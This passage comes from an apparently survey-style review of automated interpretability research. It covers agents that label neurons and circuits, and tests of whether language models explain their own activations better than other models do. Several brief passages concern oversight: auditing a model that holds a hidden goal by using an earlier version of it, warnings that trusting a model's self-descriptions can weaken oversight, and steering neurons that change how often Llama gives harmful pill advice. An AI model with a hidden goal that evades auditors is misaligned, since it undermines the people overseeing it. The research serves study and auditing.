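These scores compare predictions with measured activations of the target, but most of the test texts again activated the neuron strongly, so Transluce's method, like OpenAI's, tends to favour labels that are too broad. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that Transluce's description of when one neuron in layer 28 activates does not mention John, although the neuron promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This fits the finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that labels based on activating texts tend to miss effects on the output.

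### From one-shot labels to experiments

A one-shot labeller writes its description from evidence that someone else has selected, while an agent can gather its own. The agent proposes several descriptions, writes texts for which they make different predictions, runs those texts through the target model and revises the descriptions based on the results. For example, it can distinguish between "the word stop" and "stop after don't" with a single text containing "bus stop".

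This approach goes back to MAIA, the "multimodal automated interpretability agent" that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2024. It tested neurons in vision models by generating and editing images. In earlier systems, people decided which experiments to run and a language model analysed the results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues credit MAIA with showing that an agent could also design the experiments.

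*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) applied the idea to language models. The system has one loop for finding features and another for explaining them. The main targets were SAE features of Google's Gemma 2 models, and the explainers were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

In the explaining loop, the agent writes 12 texts for each candidate description that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through Gemma and records the activations. Seven metrics then rank the candidates. Four depend on a language model's judgement: detection, fuzzing, a rating of how well each text fits the description, and an overall rating of the description. A fifth uses a small embedding model to compare the meaning of the description with that of the texts.

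Only the remaining two work directly with the size of the measured activations. One is a $t$-test of whether the feature is more active on the texts that should activate it. The other is Cohen's $d$, which gives the size of the difference,

$$d = \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}},$$

where $\bar a^{+}$ and $\bar a^{-}$ are the average activations on the two sets of texts and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a set. A value above 0.8 counts as large. The agent looks at the metrics on which a description did worst, writes a revised version and tests again.

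One of their examples is a feature in Gemma's first layer that responds mainly to informal French. The one-shot label did not mention French. The five descriptions follow, shortened and with some of their scores.

| Description | Detection | Fuzzing | Judge's rating | Cohen's $d$ | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot: knowledge and understanding, especially of technology and troubleshooting | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.07 |
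| Revision 1: colloquial French in informal discussion of technology | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Revision 2: informal French, especially about technology and online communication | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Revision 3: informal French, with a focus on technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Revision 4: informal French, with a focus on technology and practical usage | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 3.21 |

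The agent settled on revision 2. Adding French to the label improved it, but the detection score barely changed because the faulty label had already scored 0.89. The improvement showed clearly in the measured activations. But revision 3 means almost the same as revision 2, and the texts written to fit it activated the feature less than the controls did. Most of that difference must come from the particular texts, so 24 texts are too few to rank descriptions this similar. None of the seven metrics separately tests whether the French has to be about technology, so the final label may be too narrow on that point.

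Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description was best for 79% of features with Gemini, 83% with Claude and 64% with GPT-4o mini, and they conclude that refinement consistently beats one-shot labelling. These results do not support that conclusion. Each one-shot label was compared with four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that figure, and the GPT-4o mini result is well below it. In the largest run, which covered 1,500 features with GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won 39% of the time and no single round of revision won more than 18%.

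A fairer comparison would give the one-shot labeller as many attempts as the agent, as Transluce did, or the same budget. With GPT-4o mini, refining a description cost 34 times as much as writing one. The French example shows that an agent can repair a bad label, but not how often it does. The win rates don't show whether Gemini benefits from sharing a developer with Gemma, because each explainer competed only against its own labels.

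One advantage of agents is that they can report more than one answer. For another Gemma feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both scored well, and all the revisions ranked below them. The system flagged the feature as having several meanings and returned the competing descriptions. In *NeuronScope* (2026), agents first separate a neuron's meanings, then use its activations to revise the explanations. On three open models, these explanations predicted activations better than single-pass labels did.

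The other loop looks for features when nobody knows which ones to explain. Given groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, it records every feature's activation and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active in one group. This produces far too many candidates, so a language model judges which to keep. For Semitic languages, it kept six of 3,394. The features that passed this screening were more active on prompts from their own category than on random prompts, which is expected because the search selected them for that difference.

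Steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation, gives better evidence. Gemma normally continued "Hello, my name is" with "Michael" and mentioned the University of Iowa. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified a feature labelled as Spanish language and culture, the name became "Carlos" and the university was in Costa Rica. However, steering is optional in their system and does not normally count towards the ranking.

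They also tried the system on a small model with mostly zero weights, trained on Python code. Leo Gao and colleagues had designed the model to have simple circuits, and had identified by hand four neurons that handle quotation marks. The search found two of them, one for single quotes and one for double quotes. It missed a neuron that responds to both kinds, because the search looks for differences between groups of prompts, and single and double quotes were in different groups.

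The agent then described 14 of the neurons it had found and wrote test texts for each. On average, its descriptions matched the neurons' real activations on 75% of the texts, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Goodfire's agents and the neurons of Qwen

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire used research agents to study the neurons of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer and larger model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are far easier to describe than the low scores of 2023 suggested, provided one focuses on their strong activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that the weak activations that don't fit a neat label contribute little.

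For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into modes, each a distinct job that the neuron does. Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. An example of the second kind is a neuron for "Colorado" that also has a rare mode for "tornado". This sets a higher standard for descriptions than Transluce's, which relies on the texts that activate a neuron, because those texts do not show how the rest of the network uses it.

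Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines, which matters because a researcher who is flexible about what counts as one job might find a few tidy modes in almost anything. Heap and colleagues had shown how easily a network that has learned nothing can produce good-looking explanations.

The agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues evaluated with four tests: detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis. In detection, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is again a weak test, because labels that are too broad can still pass it. Mode classification concerns which of a neuron's roles is involved.

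In simulation, as in OpenAI's ablation test, predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the predicted activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the model's error by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the predicted activations would undo about 0.006.

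In input synthesis, the judge writes texts based on the description, and these made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The result doesn't depend on the judge's assessment, because it is measured from the neuron's activation in Qwen. A description must contain something true to pass. It could still be too broad, because a single text that activates the neuron strongly enough will beat the record, whereas the re-test by Huang and colleagues also counted the phrases on which a neuron didn't fire.

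In the informal companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the OpenAI project he started in 2023, 1.7% of neurons were interpretable on the most generous measure. Better explainers can account for only part of this increase, because the target, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron also changed. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how far one looks into the weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

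Researchers can also test descriptions by using them to choose neurons for a task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open-weight models, based on the neurons' descriptions, top texts and effects on the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

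### Describing whole circuits

A circuit diagram for a single prompt may contain hundreds of features or neurons. To make it readable, a researcher sorts them into named groups such as "Texas" or "say a capital", which can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to do this for diagrams of Gemma-2-2B, at 3 to 61 cents per diagram. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five activating texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and made a final pass to merge groups and correct mistakes.

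Patel and colleagues compared the automated groups with those that people had made for 15 diagrams. A language model wrote a description of every group, then used it to try to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features. It was right about 82% of the time for both automated and human groups, and 55% for random groups. In a second test, which matched a group's description to the description of one of its members, the automated groups did better than the human ones. But that test only compares model-written texts with each other and doesn't involve Gemma.

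They also ran 100 prompts like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of them. GPT-5 mini can work out that step from the prompt alone, but it can't form a group for it without suitable features. The researchers also checked the groups on Gemma itself. Switching a group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. The method was less successful on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

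Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe neurons by their causes and effects instead of by activating texts. If a neuron has activation $a$ and the model gives the next token $j$ a score of $y_j$, the neuron's contribution to that token is

$$a \times \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial a}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 2 and the score for "Austin" rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the neuron contributes 0.6 to that score. A similar calculation shows how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The system groups neurons that are similar in both their inputs and their effects, using the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects therefore tend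 to be in different groups.

The target model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Transluce's Llama explainer and simulator, both retrained copies of the target, wrote and simulated the descriptions of what activates a group. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same for the descriptions of the group's effects, and Claude Opus 4.6 condensed the two descriptions into a short label. Arora and colleagues took human labels for comparison from eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas prompt in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

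An expert's descriptions of what activates these groups scored 0.78, and Llama's scored 0.77. For descriptions of the groups' effects, the expert scored 0.65 and Claude scored 0.81. Both models had the advantage of submitting the best of 20 attempts, and Claude was also interpreting its own wording. Llama, which is descended from the target model, did no better against the expert than Claude, which is unrelated to it, though the two had different tasks.

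Arora and colleagues then switched off groups that the system had formed by itself, and the effects fit the groups' labels well. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without the group for the first token of a capital city, the top answer became "Texas".

The results of a second application were less clear. Llama sometimes gives dangerous advice when an impatient user asks about leftover pills. Arora and colleagues switched off groups of neurons or doubled their activations, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 50 answers for each change. Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful.

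| Label of the group | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the "pills safety redirect" group makes harmful answers much more common, as its label suggests. Going by its label, switching off "medication safety deflection" should have had the same effect, but it eliminated harmful answers. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the share of harmful answers when it should have reduced it. Some of this may be a side effect of disabling dozens of neurons at once. Arora and colleagues suspect, for instance, that the third group in the table handles instruction-following in general. Even so, using these labels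 to choose which neurons to switch off would sometimes have made Llama give more harmful answers.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether a research agent explains the components of circuits better than a one-shot labeller. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied components of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, mostly attention heads. It could replace activations, see which words a head attends to and write its own prompts, and it used an average of 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched those that researchers had published for six circuits. The agent did reasonably well, but no better than Claude did with a fixed set of results and a single attempt.

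The published explanations were not always a good standard. Researchers had described one head in Pythia as attending to the previous token, but across 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Claude had also memorized at least one of the explanations. When asked about the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it listed the heads involved and their functions from memory. GPT-5 showed signs of having memorized the circuit too. An explainer and a judge from different companies can therefore agree because both were trained on the same paper.

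Haklay and colleagues mixed Claude's experimental results with shuffled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy dropped sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence at least partly. Below that level its accuracy barely changed, which could mean that Claude remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern despite the shuffled results.

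They also devised a check that needs neither published answers nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measured the change for every pair of heads, then scored how much more interchangeable heads were within groups than between groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the circuit with Mary and John, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, the one-shot labeller's −0.08 and random groups −0.28. The agent had found some real structure, though less than the researchers had. The check tests only the grouping, so a correct group with a false description would score just as well.

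## Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

Transluce's Llama explainer read only text. In November 2025, Li and colleagues from Transluce and MIT gave explainers the target model's activations. They compared how well a model explained itself with how well other models explained it after training on the same examples. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Several papers from 2026 test this hypothesis further or dispute what it means.

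### Three kinds of question

For feature descriptions, the researchers ask what kind of text activates a given direction in the target model. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate it, a good answer is "city names".

For activation patching, the explainer has to predict how the target's output would change if one of its activations were replaced. For example, the target might be completing "Paris is the capital of" when one of its activations is replaced with one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer then predicts whether the answer stays "France" or changes to, say, "Italy".

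For input ablation, a multiple-choice question includes an added hint such as "The answer is B", and the task is to predict how the target's answer would change without the hint.

In the feature and patching tasks, the explainer's prompt contains an activation as well as words. The activation fills the gap in a prompt such as "At layer 12, … encodes", replacing the list of numbers that would represent a token. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and Llama-3.1-70B uses 8,192, so a matrix $\Pi_\ell$, called a projection, first converts the activation for the larger model. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also uses 4,096, but numbers at the same position in its list and Llama's have no particular relation, so it gets a projection too. Input ablation involves no activation, so the explainer reads only the question and the hint.

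Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}(E \mid q)\right],$$

where $q$ is the question, including any inserted activation, $E$ is the reference answer, and $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. Suppose the reference answer is "city names". If the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.4, the loss is $-\ln(0.5 \times 0.4)$, or 1.61. With 0.9 for each word it falls to 0.21. The explainer is rewarded for matching the reference answer, even if that answer is wrong about the target.

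### Five explainers for Llama-3.1-8B

Li and colleagues trained five models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B: Llama-3.1-8B itself, its instruction-following version, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 SAE features held out of training, and on full activations and activation differences, two kinds of vector that no explainer had trained on. A full activation is the complete list of numbers at one token of ordinary web text, and it usually mixes many features. An activation difference comes from subtracting the activations on two paired sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

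For SAE features, GPT-4.1 mini judged how closely each description matched an existing label. For all three kinds of vector, a simulator used the description to predict how strongly each token in a text would match the vector. The simulator scores below are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | SAE features, match with label | SAE features, simulator | Full activations | Activation differences |
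|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

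The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar feature in the training set. The untrained Llama receives the vector and defines it as if it were a word. Li and colleagues tried five strengths of the vector and kept the best result, which favours this baseline.

On SAE features, the unrelated Qwen scored only about six points below the target. On full activations, it scored less than half of what the target did, and both Qwen and the 70B model did worse than copying the nearest label. Both had learned to label SAE features but lost much of that skill on other activations, while the target's close relatives lost far less.

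Llama-3.1-8B also needed fewer examples than Qwen to learn to match the labels of SAE features, which is useful because labels cost money to produce. With 0.8% of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, Llama reached 71% of its final score on this task, while Qwen reached 35%. On full activations, Llama reached 89% of its final score (about 44 points) and Qwen reached 46% (about 10 points). However, the untrained Llama already scored 43.3 on full activations, so this small training set added almost nothing there.

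### Similar activations matter more than size

Llama-3-8B described the target's activations as well as the target did, since the 0.4-point difference on full activations is within the margin of error. In a smaller experiment on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-following version scored 57.1 at matching the feature labels, compared with 43.5 for the target and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Taken literally, the privileged access hypothesis fails here, because another model explained Gemma better than Gemma explained itself. The results support the weaker claim that a model and its close relatives explain that model better than unrelated models do.

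Li and colleagues suggest that this advantage comes from similar activations. They ran the models on the same texts and compared activations at the same layer and token. Similarity to the target was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the instruct version, 21% for the 70B model after alignment, and 0.1% for Qwen. Scores on full activations follow the same order. The correlation is weak evidence by itself because it covers only four models, three of them Llamas. The 70B model is also an exception on SAE features, where it matched the target's simulator score despite its low similarity.

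The two versions of the 70B model provide better evidence, because they differ only in how the projection started. One began with random numbers. The other began with a projection that the researchers had already trained to turn the target's activation on a text into the 70B model's own activation on that text, by minimising

$$\left\|h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}\right\|_2 ,$$

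where $\mathcal{E}$ is the explainer and $\mathcal{M}$ the target. This raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The 70B model evidently had the ability to describe much of what was in the activations, but could not read them in the target's coordinates.

The size of that gain may be exaggerated. Li and colleagues trained both the 70B model and the projection with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, so a random projection may have been unable to improve much. Qwen's projection also started from random numbers, and they report no aligned version for it. The 29-point gap between Llama and Qwen on full activations therefore combines any real advantage of being from the same model family with a translation problem that aligning the projection might partly solve.

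The success of siblings is useful to auditors because it suggests that an earlier version of a model might read the model's activations nearly as well as an exact copy would. If the model has a hidden goal, an exact copy would share it, but a version from before the training that instilled the goal would not. The earlier version could still share any confusion the model acquired before that training, and Li and colleagues did not test the idea on a model with a hidden goal.

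### Predicting what an intervention will do

For the other two tasks, the researchers can measure the reference answers by making the change, running the target and recording its output. An exact match requires the explainer to predict both whether the answer changes and what it is afterwards.

| Target | Explainer | Activation patching, exact match (%) | Input ablation, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
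| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B without the activation | 59.9 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B without the activation | 45.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 8.1 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the result can't be due simply to Qwen being a better explainer than Llama.

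It is less clear that the explainers succeeded by reading activations. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen on the patching task without showing it the patched activation, its score fell by only 4.1 points, and it still beat Llama, which had the activation. The same happened with Llama as the target. Most of the accuracy must come from the text of the prompt, which includes the possible answers, and from the explainer's tendency to answer as the target would. An explainer can therefore be right about the target while relying on what it already knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this problem.

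In input ablation, there is no activation to read. To predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself and ignore the hint. Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong and which wrong answers it picks. The 25-point gap is therefore strong evidence that a model is good at predicting its own answers, but only weak evidence that it has access to its internals.

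Training made a large difference here. Untrained Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the hint had changed the answer in about two-thirds of the test questions. If asked whether a hint had influenced it, the untrained model would usually have wrongly answered no.

### Where the training answers come from

The reference answers for feature descriptions are less reliable, because another model wrote them. Li and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site's default labels come from GPT-4o mini. Even when the explainer is a copy of the target, it learns to describe features from labels written by an unrelated model.

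Some of these labels are wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero and attributed about 27% of the failures to the explainer, about 44% to poor reference labels, and the rest to mistakes by the judge or features that are almost never active. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its label described technical terms about computational processes, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. The explainer's descriptions of held-out features also scored slightly higher than the labels on the simulator's measure, 45.1 to 43.3.

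An explainer can do better than its training labels when the errors in those labels are random. If a few labels for contrast features are wrong in unrelated ways, the explainer still learns the pattern that the others share. But if GPT-4o mini consistently makes the same error, such as writing labels that are too broad, the explainer can learn that error too.

The scores may not reveal such an error. The judge compares descriptions with labels from the same source, so an inherited mistake counts as a success. The simulator is a better check because it predicts real activations, but Li and colleagues trained it on Neuronpedia labels too, so it may have learned to interpret vague phrases the way GPT-4o mini uses them.

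He and colleagues tried to correct the labels with measurements from the target. They started with instruction-following models from the same families as their Gemma and Llama targets, and first trained these explainers on Neuronpedia's default labels. Each explainer then wrote several descriptions of a feature, and a separate model wrote texts to fit each description. The researchers ran these texts through the target and trained the explainer to produce descriptions whose texts activated the feature strongly. They then repeated the process once with the improved explainer.

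One test measured whether texts written from a feature's description activated that feature. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the trained explainer's descriptions scored 58.4, compared with 55.7 for labels by the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 33.9 for the default labels. For one Gemma feature, the default label mentioned web development, and a text written from it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer identified the Dart programming language, and a text written from its description activated the feature more strongly than any recorded example.

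However, the training signal can still give full marks to a description that is too broad or too narrow because, as in Goodfire's input-synthesis test, one strongly activating text is enough. On a separate test of how well descriptions identify activating texts, the explainer sometimes beat GPT-5's labels by only a tiny margin, and in one Gemma layer it did slightly worse. He and colleagues did not train unrelated explainers in the same way, so their results don't show whether it helped that the explainer was related to the model it explained.

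Li and colleagues warn that accurate self-descriptions could lead people to build oversight that relies on them too heavily, or to trust a model more than they should. They say that people in high-stakes settings must always check such descriptions against more rigorous methods. The check is simple for patching and input ablation, because an auditor can make the change and run the target model. A feature description needs a re-test like the one Huang and colleagues ran on GPT-4's labels.

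### Whether this counts as introspection

Li and colleagues call this kind of work "introspective interpretability," but by the end of training, the explainer differs from the original model it describes. It also receives the activation from outside, in its prompt. These differences weaken the comparison with a person reporting a present thought, but they don't matter to an auditor, who needs an explanation of the frozen original.

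*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that an observer could not work out from the input alone, and the model must represent its own states, not just use them to do a task. Deciding whether a review is positive, for example, uses internal states but would not count as introspection.

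They attribute the advantage that Li and colleagues found to the architecture, since only a different model needs a translation. The results for the 70B model and for Llama-3-8B fit this account well, because a better translation greatly improved a poor explainer, and a sibling model with nearly the same coordinates needed no special access to the target. For feature descriptions, then, "privileged access" is mostly the ability to read the target's format.

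In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes detect when he had added a vector for some concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues found a similar ability in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. They then added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. In these trials, both models often reported, wrongly, that someone had tampered with their activations. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

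The models may therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting what has happened to their activations. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They argue that correct reports alone cannot establish that language models introspect, but they do not conclude that the models lack introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could also be accurate.

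### When the explainer changes during training

With a frozen target, if training changes how a model behaves, its explanations might describe either the old behaviour or the new. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested which in *Introspective Coupling*, using Qwen3-8B. Three of the five people who wrote the original paper also worked on this one. The team trained the model to predict how its answers would change if a hint or another part of the prompt were removed, using reference answers from the model before training, and penalised it for drifting from its original behaviour.

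The penalty reduced the drift in the model's behaviour but did not remove it. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, while the retrained model answers B both times. The reference answer, that removing the hint changes the model's answer, is then no longer true. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the retrained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the model drifted much further and described its old behaviour better than its new one.

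To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the retrained model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the retrained model itself. They also patched activations, and changes that shifted the model's answer shifted its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. The explanation seems to reuse much of the computation that produces the answer.

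An explanation that responds to changes inside the model is stronger evidence of faithfulness than one that matches a label. It need not involve introspection in the strong sense, since the model could work out its answer to the altered question and report the result. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model is aware of its own processing.

They also tested how much error in the training answers this method can tolerate. When they replaced 30% of the reference answers with random wrong ones, the model still learned to explain its own behaviour, but at 40% it failed. In another experiment, they trained Qwen only on answers that described Llama, which agreed with Qwen's in 53% of cases. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still matched Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's. A model can use its own behaviour to correct these answers, but the same may not hold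 for feature labels, because a model does not ordinarily produce descriptions of its features that could correct them.

### A failure to find the advantage

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for privileged access in a wider range of behaviour. Using real conversations, they had an AI agent search for odd responses and test what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The explainer has to predict whether such an edit will change the behaviour.

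Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make these predictions about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples in each case. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained predictors matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the targets and saw only the conversation.

This conflicts with the input ablation results for the same two model families, and Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why. The advantage may be fragile, or a wider task may need more data, because a model must learn how the target generally behaves before inside information helps. Drift during training does not seem to be the cause, because Qwen's predictions did not improve in a separate run that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged with a penalty like that of Guo and colleagues.

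The form of the task may also matter. A model can often work out its answer to a multiple-choice question in a single step and then compare it with the answer it gave. But to predict whether an edit would change something in a long response, the model may have to write that response, which the yes-or-no format does not allow.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids that restriction by letting a model explain its behaviour in words. Other models then used the explanations to predict what the first model would do. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning.

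The evidence that models have special access to the causes of their behaviour is therefore mixed and depends on the task. These behavioural tests cast doubt on how far the input ablation result generalises. They do not affect the finding that close relatives read a target's activations better, because none of the tests gave an explainer any activations. Shared coordinates are enough to explain that finding.

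## Whether an explanation reports the target's knowledge or the explainer's

An explainer that uses the same activation space as the target usually also shares its knowledge, which makes its correct answers hard to interpret. Suppose Llama processes a sentence about paella, and a copy of Llama receives one of the resulting activations and has to name the dish's country of origin. If the copy outputs "Spain", the activation may have encoded the country, or it may have encoded only "paella" and the copy supplied the country from its own weights. In the second case, the answer shows only that the input mentioned paella, which an auditor can see by reading the input.

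### Patchscopes, SelfIE and LatentQA

Two methods from early 2024 put activations into words without training the explainer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run the target on one prompt and copy the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ at token $i$ and layer $\ell$. They then insert it into a second prompt, which asks for the information they want:

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\left(h_i^{\ell}\right).$$

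The left-hand side is the activation to overwrite in the second prompt, at token $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$. If the same model runs both prompts, $f$ can leave the activation unchanged. Otherwise, $f$ is a learned translation. If the second prompt is "The capital of X is" and a country's activation replaces the one at X, the model should name that country's capital. In another example, the model decoded activations from successive layers at the end of "Alexander the Great" first as Great Britain, then as the Great Depression, and finally as Alexander.

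The model keeps computing after the insertion, so it can add information that the activation did not contain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and guarantee only that the model receives nothing else from the original prompt.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar method, with prompts such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message". They noticed that the model often carried on writing after it had described the activation. It might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when the activation held only "Mount Everest". They therefore score each word $t_i$ by how much the activation raises its probability,

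$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}),$$

where $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ the words written so far and $h$ the activation. If the activation raises the probability of "Mount" from almost 0 to 0.70, "Mount" scores 0.70. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.88 without it, it scores 0.02.

This score identifies words that the model would have written without the activation, but not facts that the model recalls because of the activation. In "The dish comes from Spain", the word "Spain" would score highly even if the activation contained only "paella".

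Models that haven't been trained to interpret inserted activations can also do it poorly. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in December 2024, therefore fine-tunes the explainer on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, the target is instructed to talk like a pirate, and the explainer learns to answer a question about the assistant's tone. According to Barez and colleagues, a commercial language model writes the instructions and the question-answer pairs. The explainer receives the activations of many tokens at once, whereas Patchscopes and SelfIE normally insert just one token's activation.

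### How much the input text can explain

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., ICML 2026) examines earlier tests of these methods. Each test text mentions something, such as a dish or an athlete, and the explainer has to supply a related fact. An answer counts as correct if the fact appears in its first 20 tokens.

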